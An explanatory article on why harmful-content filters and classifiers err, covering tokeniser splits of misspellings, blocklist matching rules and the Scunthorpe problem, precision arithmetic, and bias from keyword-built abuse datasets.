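# How Harmful-Content Classifiers Fail on Word Fragments and Altered Spelling

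## How software turns text into a harmful or harmless verdict

Harmful-content detection automatically sorts text into what a set of rules permits and what it forbids. Social networks use it to find threats, harassment and sexual material, schools use it to block web pages, and AI companies use it to keep chatbots from helping with weapons or computer attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter, far more than any staff could read. A program therefore gives the first verdict on most text, and often the only one.

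Such programs can mark a harmless text as harmful (a false positive) or a harmful text as harmless (a false negative). Many mistakes of both kinds arise because the program relies on lexical fragments, which are words or parts of words that it uses as evidence about the whole text. A harmless message may contain a fragment usually associated with harm, and a harmful message may contain none.

Developers use three main kinds of program, often together. A blocklist is a list of words or strings whose presence triggers an action such as blocking, removal or review. A classifier is a program that gives a text a score or label, such as harmful or harmless, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also act as a classifier if a developer gives it written rules and asks for a verdict. The three differ in how they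 handle a harmless sentence a vet might write, such as "Your kitten will bleed if you cut her claws too short."

### The blocklist

A blocklist program compares the characters of a text with those of each entry on a list. Blocklists are still used alongside newer methods. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, lets customers screen text for up to 10,000 terms of their own, in addition to using its AI classifiers. Microsoft's instructions use the sample entries "bleed" and "blood" to screen the threat "I want to beat you till you bleed". The service reports which entry matched and where in the text, and separately gives the classifier's severity score for categories such as hate and violence. Customers can also set the service to stop at the first match without running the classifier.

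With "bleed" on the list, the vet's sentence produces the same match as the threat. The words "kitten" and "claws" have no effect because they are not on the list. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* explains that in a related Azure product, the customer sets each entry as either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that covers a family of strings. Whether an entry can match inside a longer word is a separate choice that has long caused problems. In every version, the verdict depends on whether a matching string is present, so an exact entry for "bleed" does not match "blead".

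### The classifier and its tokens

A trained classifier can take the whole sentence into account. It may have learned from its examples that "bleed" is usually harmless near "kitten" and "claws" but usually a threat near "beat you". Because a neural network computes with numbers, a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Each token has an identification number that points to a list of values, called an embedding, which training has adjusted to reflect how people use the token. The network combines the embeddings into a score, and the text counts as harmful if the score is above a chosen threshold.

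There are too many words for a model to list each one as a separate unit. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that translation models of the time typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words, while the number of names, compounds and inflected forms is unlimited. They proposed a subword vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word parts into which the tokeniser can split any text. The tokeniser keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. Nearly all language models came to use subword vocabularies, and three methods of splitting are common.

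Sennrich and colleagues adapted byte-pair encoding, or BPE, from data compression. Training starts with single characters. The program counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until it reaches the number of merges set in advance by the developer. To split a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges in the same order. In a toy example, Sennrich and colleagues trained on the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges produced, among other symbols, "low" and a word-final "er", so the tokeniser split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

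WordPiece, the tokeniser used by Google's BERT language model, finds the longest entry in its existing vocabulary that matches the start of a word, cuts it off, and does the same with the remainder (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). Pieces from inside a word are marked "##", so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". WordPiece never goes back to try a different cut. If no entry fits the remainder, it replaces the whole word, including the pieces already matched, with a single "unknown" token, so one unfamiliar character can remove a word from the classifier's evidence.

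The Unigram method compares whole splits. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gave each piece a probability and defined the probability of a split as the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

P(split) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × … × p(last piece)

The tokeniser chooses the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. To build the vocabulary, the program starts with far more pieces than it needs, estimates their probabilities from a body of text, and calculates how much worse the vocabulary would fit that text if each piece were removed. It keeps the most useful pieces, say 80%, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. It always keeps single characters, so it can still split any word made of known characters.

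### "Kitten" and "kiten"

A small invented vocabulary shows what these rules do to a misspelling. It contains the single letters and six longer pieces: "en", "ki", "kit", "ten", "kitten" and "kite". Real tokenisers would not share a vocabulary, because they build them in different ways. This example also leaves out the WordPiece marks. The assumed BPE merges, in the order learned, are e + n, k + i, ki + t, t + en, kit + ten and kit + e.

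All three methods keep "kitten" whole. Now the writer drops one "t".

| Method | Rule | "kitten" | "kiten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | longest match first | kitten | kite + n |
| BPE | learned merges, in order | kitten | kit + en |
| Unigram | most probable split | kitten | ki + ten |

WordPiece splits "kiten" into "kite" + "n" because "kite" is the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word. BPE first merges "e" and "n", then builds "ki" and "kit", which leaves "kit" + "en". The later merge that would make "kite" can't apply because the "e" is already part of "en". For Unigram, suppose the probabilities are 0.001 for "kite", 0.020 for "n", 0.002 for "kit", 0.008 for "en", 0.004 for "ki" and 0.010 for "ten". Unigram then chooses "ki" + "ten", which has a probability of 0.000040, over "kite" + "n" at 0.000020 and "kit" + "en" at 0.000016. It keeps "kitten" whole as long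 as the word's own probability, say 0.0005, exceeds the 0.000020 for "kit" + "ten".

None of the resulting tokens relates to cats. In training, the embedding of "kitten" came to resemble those of "cat" and "puppy" because the words appear in similar sentences. The embedding for "kite" reflects sentences about wind and string, the one for "kit" reflects sentences about equipment, and the one for "ten" reflects sentences about quantities. Fragments such as "n" and "en" occur in so many unrelated words that they carry little meaning. The tokeniser has no rule that treats "kiten" and "kitten" as nearly the same word. The misspelling replaces one token with two others, although a person who sees "kiten" next to "claws" easily corrects it.

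The effect can occur without a change of spelling. Kudo listed several ways to split the sentence "Hello World" using the same vocabulary. One split gave the numbers 13586, 137 and 255, and another gave 320, 7363 and 255. A translation model treats the two as completely different inputs. A tokeniser usually splits the same string the same way every time, so the model never receives the other versions. This consistency doesn't protect against a misspelling, because a misspelling changes the string itself.

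Misspelling "kitten" as "kiten" shifts the score of the vet's sentence. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might give the correctly spelled sentence 0.35, because "kitten" and "claws" offset "bleed" and "cut", but give the misspelled version 0.55, which would be a false positive. These figures are invented, and the shift could be smaller or go the other way. Misspelling the threatening word in a real threat can lower the score below the threshold and produce a false negative. Later layers of the network combine neighbouring tokens, so a model trained on enough examples of a particular misspelling can learn what it stands for, but it has few examples of rare misspellings to learn from.

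In *Charformer*, Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021) argue that models handle rare words and altered spelling poorly because the algorithms that build their vocabularies split words by frequency alone, without regard to similarity of meaning. Altered spelling here means any accidental or deliberate change to a word's characters that leaves it readable to people. One remedy is a byte-level model, which reads the raw bytes of a text and has no fixed subword vocabulary.

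### The large language model as classifier

A developer who uses a large language model as a classifier gives it written rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for this task that anyone may download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the content to be classified, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A conventional classifier, by contrast, "never actually sees the safety policy". People apply the policy when they label thousands of training examples, and the classifier learns a rule from what the examples marked harmful have in common. If most of those examples contain the same few words, the classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as the rule. A developer can rewrite a policy prompt in minutes, but changing a conventional classifier's policy requires retraining it.

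OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and a few short borderline examples. The content to be classified follows the policy, and the model can answer with 1 for a violation or 0 for none. One sample policy, on dangerous challenges that spread among teenagers online, permits a question about why a particular challenge involving too much of a common medicine is dangerous, but forbids a message that urges someone to try it. Both texts name the challenge, so a blocklist containing that name would flag both, while the policy distinguishes them by the writer's purpose.

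Given a policy against threats of violence, such a model can correctly allow the vet's sentence because it is advice that warns against the injury. Some systems of this type also produce a score. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) answers "safe" or "unsafe" and derives a confidence score from the probability of the first token of its answer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that apply a policy from the prompt, includes a prompt that asks for a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. Developers can set a threshold on either score, as they can with a conventional classifier.

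A language model that follows a written policy still reads tokens, so it still depends on the tokeniser. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the spelling of their test questions the same and changed only how the words were cut into tokens. For example, "revolution" can be one token or the four pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Random alternative cuts reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about one billion parameters by 29.8%. That figure probably overstates the everyday effect, because the study's main test set is about the letters inside words, where the cuts matter most. A larger Llama model lost much less accuracy on general benchmarks, dropping from 78.2% to 73.8% on easy school science questions and from 81.4% to 80.2% on questions about everyday physical tasks. None of these tests involved harmful content, but they show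 that the same characters can lead to different answers when only the cuts differ.

OpenAI also found that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform carries, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. OpenAI sets the small classifiers to catch as much as possible. This makes sense because the larger model can clear their false positives but never receives the texts they miss.

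### Three causes of error

The errors in all these systems have three main causes, and they call for different remedies.

A program may wrongly match a word's letters inside other text, as when a blocklist entry for "hell" matches "shell". Rules about where a word begins and ends prevent many of these errors. A tokeniser that finds "kite" in "kiten" makes a similar mistake, although its result is only one input to a score.

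In other cases the program matches the piece correctly, but the context is harmless. The vet's sentence does contain the word "bleed" in its ordinary sense, so no rule about word boundaries will help. The program has to take the rest of the sentence into account, which it can do only if its training examples or policy included harmless uses of the word.

Lastly, a harmful text may contain no piece that the classifier recognizes as harmful. "I know where you park, and I will be there tonight" can be a serious threat, yet every word in it is ordinary. Altered spelling has the same result when it turns a familiar harmful word into tokens that the classifier has not learned to connect with harm. These cases produce false negatives, while wrong matches and harmless contexts mostly produce false positives. A longer blocklist reduces false negatives, but each new entry can also produce a wrong match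 or a right match in a harmless context.

### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often a system goes wrong. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. A higher threshold lowers the false-positive rate but normally also lowers recall, because the system no longer flags some harmful texts with middling scores.

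Recall and the false-positive rate each concern one group of texts, the harmful or the harmless. Precision mixes the two groups, and so it depends on how common harm is. Let s be the share of all texts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Correct flags make up s × r of all texts, and false flags make up (1 − s) × f. Therefore:

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

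Take 100,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,880 flagged messages, 900 are harmful, so precision is 31% and more than two in three flags are false. The classifier labels almost 98% of all messages correctly, but that accuracy means little here because a program that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

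The same classifier's precision depends heavily on the share of messages that are harmful. If half are harmful, as in a deliberately balanced test set, its precision is 98%. If one in a thousand is harmful, precision drops to about 4%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall when 1% of messages are harmful, a classifier can wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%.

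Meta's figures suggest that a large platform can reach that region. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. For an earlier period, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes affected fewer than one in a thousand of all the items people produced. Nearly all content is harmless, so the second figure is close to a false-positive rate, and it is at least twenty times lower than the 2% in the example. Meta estimated these figures itself from samples of the content it acted against. They cover the work of human reviewers as well as software, and they don't measure recall.

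Meta also publishes a measure called prevalence, which it defines as the share of views that showed forbidden content. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.07% to 0.08% for nudity and sexual activity on Facebook and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. Prevalence is based on views rather than posts, so it can't serve as s in the formula. A post that a million people saw counts a million times, and one that the software removed before anyone saw it doesn't count. Estimating s requires a random sample of everything people posted, including what the system removed, and someone must read and label each item.

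## Matching parts of words: the Scunthorpe filter

In April 1996, people in Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, could not open accounts with AOL, then one of the biggest internet providers. AOL's profanity filter rejected the town's name because it contains a four-letter obscene word. Programmers now call it the "Scunthorpe problem" when a filter finds a banned word inside a longer, unrelated one.

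AOL first responded by changing the town's name without changing the filter. According to the online newsletter Tedium (2016), customer support told one user that the town now had a different spelling for signing in to AOL. When the Scunthorpe Evening Telegraph asked, an AOL spokeswoman confirmed the renaming and said the company was working on a fix. The New Daily (2018) gives the spelling on AOL's servers as "Sconthorpe".

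ITBusiness.ca's *The "Scunthorpe Problem"* explains that the name probably comes from an Old Norse phrase for the farmstead of a man called Skuma. English speakers divide the name into "scun" and "thorpe". The obscene string takes three letters from the first part and one from the second, so it doesn't match any part that people hear. A program that only compares characters has no information about where the parts of a word begin.

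On 29 April, RISKS Digest (1996), a moderated online forum about computer failures, printed readers' reactions to the new spelling. One reader pointed out that AOL's "o" had turned an English vulgarity into the equivalent French one. Another noted that the first two letters of "America" have the same meaning in Turkish, so AOL might have to rename itself too. Any short string is likely to be rude in some language, so the designers of a filter for a worldwide service have to decide which languages it should cover.

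After the AOL case, Facebook also stopped users from promoting any post that named the town. The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word 'Scunthorpe' in them* describes how the band October Drift discovered the block, which also kept local businesses from advertising on the site. Each company keeps its own list of blocked words, so correcting one company's list doesn't help users of another.

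### Later incidents

Surnames cause the same trouble as place names. In May 2020 the British political adviser Dominic Cummings was in the news for days, but Twitter's filter kept hashtags containing his surname out of its trending topics. *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, quotes a report that several misspellings of the name trended instead. Readers still understood these misspellings, which spread further because Twitter's auto-complete offered a misspelled hashtag to users who began typing the correct one.

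Filters can also block technical terms, because programmers often join words without spaces. In January 2014 the filters of some British internet providers reportedly blocked an update to the online game *League of Legends*. One of its files was named "VarusExpirationTimer", in which the last letter of "Varus" and the first two of "Expiration" form the word "sex".

Some filters replace the matching string and let the rest of the message through. In 2001 Yahoo introduced an email filter to stop messages from running program code on the recipient's computer. It replaced words used in code with harmless ones, such as "eval" with "review" and "expression" with "statement", even in ordinary text and inside longer words, so "medieval" became "medireview". These errors were harder for senders to notice than a blocked message, and the altered text looked as if the sender had written it. Matching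 only whole words would have left "medieval" intact, but it would still have changed "facial expression" to "facial statement".

In a more recent case, a filter matched a whole term but assigned it the wrong meaning. The BBC reported in November 2025 that Facebook had restored the cerebral palsy charity CP Teens UK's page after the page had been offline for a year. Facebook's filters against child exploitation had treated "CP" as an abbreviation of "child pornography".

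### Four matching rules

In Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a linguist considers searching for substrings much more dangerous than searching for whole words. A substring is any unbroken run of characters, including one inside a longer word. Developers have tried to reduce the danger with progressively more detailed rules. An invented blocklist with three entries, "ass", "sex" and "breast", can illustrate these rules.

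The loosest rule flags a text if an entry occurs anywhere in it. A whole-word rule flags an entry only if it has a boundary on both sides, such as a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text. A whole-word rule with exceptions adds a list of permitted words or phrases, here only "breast cancer". The regular expression in this example flags every word that begins with an entry, so it also catches plurals and other endings.

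| Harmless text | Any substring | Whole word | Whole word with exceptions | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex library | flagged | passed | passed | passed |
| first-class stamps | flagged | passed | passed | passed |
| sextant for sale | flagged | passed | passed | flagged |
| breast cancer support | flagged | flagged | passed | flagged |
| the ass ate the hay | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
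| **False positives** | **5** | **2** | **1** | **3** |

The whole-word rule prevents errors like Scunthorpe's. The exception prevents one more, but only because somebody thought of that phrase in advance. "Breast screening" would still be blocked. Developers often add exceptions after a complaint. In 2008, the New Zealand town of Whakatāne added its own name to a list of exceptions after the filter on its free wireless service blocked searches for the town because of how the first syllable sounds.

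The regular expression does worse than the plain whole-word rule here because it allows any ending. A better pattern could list the permitted endings or exclude "sextant" by name. Its accuracy would be limited by how well its author knows the vocabulary, and each addition would need testing against words it might catch by accident.

### What whole-word matching costs

The table contains only harmless texts, so the rules that match least do best on it. The results differ for three insulting texts: "you asses", "you dumbass", and a hashtag that runs the words "you are an ass" together. The substring rule catches all three, while the whole-word rule, with or without the exception, misses them because "ass" never appears as a separate word. The regular expression catches the plural but misses the compound and the hashtag because other letters come before "ass". Allowing any letters before the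 entry as well as after it would catch all three, but would make the pattern equivalent to the substring rule.

A developer can instead list every inflection and compound separately. That works for a few common insults, but people coin new compounds all the time, and each one passes the filter until someone adds it.

Whole-word matching works much less well in some languages than in English. German writes compounds as single words, so a whole-word filter misses a listed insult when a writer attaches another noun to it. Searching for substrings instead brings back the Scunthorpe problem. German often puts a linking "s" between the parts of a compound, and if the next part begins with "ex", the result contains "sex". A well-known example is "Staatsexamen", the state examination that future German lawyers and doctors take.

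Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. A whole-word filter for these languages needs another program to split the text into words, and a wrong split can cause a false match or hide a real one. A filter that skips this step has to match characters wherever they occur. In July 2011, after rumours that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, searches in China for his surname produced a notice that the law did not allow the results to appear. His surname is written with the character for "river", which is also in the Chinese name for the Yangtze, and searches for the Yangtze produced the same notice.

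Word boundaries also don't help when a listed word is used in an innocent sense, like "bleed" in the vet's sentence. A few months before the Scunthorpe affair, AOL banned the word "breast" from its public bulletin boards and chat groups. It reversed the ban after several days of protests by breast cancer patients, according to a Boston Globe report cited in an American Civil Liberties Union newsletter (ACLU, 1995). In 2008 a news site run by the American Family Association, a conservative lobby group, automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" and published an article that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual". In both cases the program matched a listed word without using its context, which a list of exceptions can supply only one phrase at a time.

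### Web addresses and the FLUX pipeline

Choosing between rules is especially hard for web addresses, because site owners routinely join words together and an address has no surrounding sentence to give context. In 2004 the designer of RomansInSussex.co.uk, a site for schoolchildren, complained that many schools and libraries blocked addresses containing "sex". A rule that matched only whole words would have allowed his site. But it would still have blocked the site of the Montreal Urban Community, a local authority whose French initials form an English slang word, because the initials appeared between full stops in the web address. A Canadian television report in 2000 found that filtering software blocked the entire site.

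Developers of language models now use address filters to remove pornography from the web pages they train on. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares such pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The system first rejects any page whose domain appears on a blocklist maintained at a university in Toulouse. It then compares the page's address with three lists of words, each with its own matching rule. The figures below come from the paper's test on 10,000 archive files.

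| Tier | What triggers rejection | Pages removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | one listed string, set off by hyphens or full stops in the path | 343 | 514,779 |
| Hard | one listed string anywhere in the address | 2,545 | 3,723,647 |
| Soft | at least two listed strings in the address | 396 | 619,897 |

The path is the part of the address after the site's name. Despite its label, the strict tier has the most cautious rule for a single match, because it requires boundaries. The hard tier doesn't require them, so it works like AOL's filter. Of the 3,284 pages that the three tiers rejected, the hard tier removed more than three-quarters. That share doesn't measure the effect of the matching rule alone, because the tiers use different lists and the hard tier checks only pages that passed the strict tier.

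An earlier filter shows why it matters which words go with which rule. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also describes three tiers, but with the first two labels reversed, so that "strict" meant a match anywhere and "hard" meant a whole word. RefinedWeb's developers limited the "strict" list to unmistakably pornographic words, which they matched anywhere because fraudulent sites might break up adult words to escape a whole-word filter. They left "ass" off that list because it occurs in "massachusetts". Words such as "orgy" had to stand alone, and milder ones such as "sex" and "escort" counted only if at least two appeared.

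FLUX's rules would produce different results for the same words. If "orgy" were on its hard list, the filter would reject any address that named the opera *Porgy and Bess*. If "sex" and "escort" were on its soft list, an Essex garage selling Ford Escort parts could match both. Requiring two strings makes an accidental match less likely but doesn't rule it out when each string can occur inside another word.

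Gowtham and colleagues report how many pages and tokens the filter removed, but not how many of the rejected pages were harmless. Their comparison of trained models can't help answer that question, because all four versions of the pipeline used the address filter. FLUX drops a word list that earlier pipelines applied to page text, but it keeps the lists for web addresses.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The hard tier's removals are listed as 0.06% of all tokens, but the 3.7 million tokens removed are only about 0.0009% of the stated total of 424.9 billion. The percentages for the address filters fit a total of roughly 6.4 billion, so these rows may come from a smaller sample than the rest of the table. The share is small either way, but the errors would be concentrated on pages about certain places and subjects, because a substring rule that rejects one address for containing "essex"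 rejects every address that contains it.

Someone could estimate what share of the hard tier's 2,545 rejected pages are harmless by reading 200 of them, chosen at random. The estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

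## Abuse datasets built with keyword lists

Word lists like those in FLUX determine which web pages a model learns from. In research on online abuse, similar lists often determine which posts a classifier is trained on, or even how each post is labelled. Many researchers search for posts that contain listed words, then pay people to read and label them. A cheaper method is to label every post with a listed word as abusive. This produces proxy labels, which a simple rule assigns without anyone judging the text. With either method, a classifier can learn to behave like a blocklist even though it doesn't contain one.

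### When the match is the label

Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, of which 500 are harmful. A keyword list matches 300 of the harmful posts and 700 harmless ones.

| | Contains a listed term | No listed term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Harmless | 700 | 8,800 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Labelling posts by keyword match gives 1,000 positive examples, of which only 300 are harmful. It labels the other 200 harmful posts harmless, so the classifier learns to let them through. A classifier that learns the rule perfectly flags exactly the 1,000 matching posts, so its precision is 30% (300/1,000) and its recall is 60% (300/500).

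The developers may never find this out if they label their test set by the same rule, because the classifier will match every label and score 100% on precision and recall. A classifier that flagged all 500 harmful posts and nothing else would score lower, with 60% precision and 30% recall, because the rule labels only 300 of those posts as harmful.

### When people read only the matches

Now suppose that readers label the 1,000 matching posts, correctly marking 300 as harmful and 700 as harmless. The harmless posts are useful because they give the classifier examples of innocent uses of the listed terms. But the readers never see the other 9,000 posts, including the 200 harmful ones that contain no listed term.

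A classifier trained on these labels sees no examples of harm without a listed term. It might score 100% on a test set taken from the same collection, but its recall on the whole site could still be as low as 60%. Harmful posts make up 30% of the collection but only 5% of the site, so precision measured on the collection will usually be higher than precision on the site.

### The Hatebase tweets

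In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) started with Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. From the tweets that contained a listed term, they randomly selected about 25,000 for people to label.

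Paid workers on the website CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. At least three workers read each tweet, and the majority's choice became its label. Workers were told to consider the context and not to assume that any single word, however offensive, made a tweet hate speech.

*HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, gives the totals for the published data.

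| Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1,430 | 5.8% |
| Offensive | 19,190 | 77.4% |
| Neither | 4,163 | 16.8% |

If the researchers had counted every match as hate speech, about 94% of their labels would have been wrong by the readers' standard. Some errors would have been absurd, because Hatebase included words such as "bird" and "charlie".

The human labels were a great improvement, but the classifier trained on them still relied heavily on particular words. For hate speech, its precision was 44% and its recall 61%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers trained the final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased that a film had given an openly queer actor the lead. It labeled as harmless a tweet declaring that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live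 in the United States, because the tweet contained no slur. Davidson and colleagues concluded that researchers need hateful training examples that don't depend on particular keywords.

### Dialect

A keyword search can also collect too much speech from one group. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a separate classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the Hatebase tweets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose vocabulary was typical of black or white Americans, according to a statistical model built from tweet locations and census data. The "black-aligned" tweets often contain African American English.

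The classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets had the largest gap. It marked 4.9% of black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, and 17.3% and 6.5%, respectively, as offensive. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the collection method. Hatebase contains thousands of terms, but some that are common in African American English appear on Twitter far more often than the rest, so the search returned a large number of tweets in that dialect, many of which the workers labelled offensive.

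To see how much the results depended on single words, the researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular term. Among tweets with a racial term that many African Americans use casually, the Hatebase classifier marked 57.8% of black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the rates were 1.7% and 1.5%. For this classifier, much of the gap in hate labels seems to come from how often each group uses a few words. But among tweets with the sexist insult, a classifier trained on a different dataset still marked black-aligned ones as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

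Nobody had labelled these test tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could have reflected real differences in abuse. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by testing a classifier on held-out labelled tweets. Among Hatebase tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

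The workers had labelled these tweets inoffensive, so mistaken labels on them can't explain the result. The classifier had learned from the other examples to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence. The problem didn't show in its overall accuracy, which was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English. Both sets of figures can be correct only if the workers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive. With that many offensive labels, a classifier could call nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive and nearly always be right.

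Sap and colleagues also tested phrases on Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%.

### Football as a sign of abuse

Classifiers can also learn to treat harmless topic words as signs of abuse. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a widely used dataset that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for 17 terms likely to appear alongside abuse. The resulting dataset contained many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, and a large share of these were sexist.

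To find the words most closely tied to abuse, Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often posts containing a word are abusive with how often posts in general are:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [P(abuse | word) / P(abuse)]

In a Twitter dataset collected almost at random, the top ten words were nearly all insults and obscenities. In the 2016 dataset, the top word was "commentator", and the top ten also included "football", "announcer" and "sport".

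They next trained a classifier on the 2016 dataset and gave it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that no more than 5% were, so more than nine in ten of the classifier's flags were false.

On its own dataset, the same kind of classifier had an F1 score of 80.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here averaged across the abusive and harmless classes and given on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered the score to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. A classifier could also do well by recognising the style of a few authors, because one account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones.

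A shortcut that works in one dataset should fail in another, so the researchers trained a classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The last column below gives each classifier's average score on those five.

| Training data | Collection | Abusive posts | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2017 | random, with abuse added | 9.6% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
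| Twitter, 2018 | random, with abuse added | 14.1% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Mixed sites, 2010 | random, with abuse added | 31.9% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Mixed sites, 2012 | chosen topics | 14.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Twitter, 2016 | chosen topics | 35.3% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Facebook, 2018 | chosen topics | 58.1% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

All six classifiers did worse on other datasets than on the ones they were trained on, and the score of the classifier trained on the 2016 tweets dropped the most. The classifiers trained on the two large random collections did well on each other's data, scoring about 85 each, although one collection came from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter.

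The datasets in the table also come from different sites, so the sampling method doesn't explain all the differences between them. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) compared random sampling with sampling by topic within each of two sources. The F1 score for abusive posts was 65.6 with random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling on Wikipedia comments, and 33.7 and 28.9 on Civil Comments. Topic sampling did worse both times, but changing the source made a bigger difference. This objection applies less to the football result, because the training and test posts both came from Twitter.

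Searching by topic can find abuse that a search for slurs would miss. In the three datasets built around chosen topics, only 33% to 51% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 65% to 77% in the other three. A search for "football", for example, can find a sneer at women commentators that contains no abusive words. But a classifier trained on such posts may learn to recognise football instead of the sneer. *Implicitly abusive language*, a later position paper, recommends dividing abuse without abusive words into subtypes and studying each separately.

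### Identity terms and counterexamples

A classifier can learn to treat a harmless word as a sign of harm even from a dataset collected without keywords. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and as non-toxic otherwise. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

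The cause was a lack of friendly or neutral examples. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample were toxic, which makes it possible to estimate how often a comment containing the word was toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A sentence containing the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic. A classifier trained on few harmless examples could learn to rely on the word and largely ignore the rest of the sentence.

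To correct this, the researchers added harmless texts that contain the suspicious words. For the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic comments, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, until comments with each term were toxic about as often as comments in general. They balanced each length range separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the Wikipedia text was not toxic, and this proxy label was accurate in 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked.

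For a test, they inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They compared the original classifier with one trained on the counterexamples and with a control trained on 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. The first two rows below give the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. The last row adds up, over all identity terms, how far each term's false-positive rate lies from the overall rate:

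Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

| | Original | Random text added | Counterexamples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Unevenness of false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |

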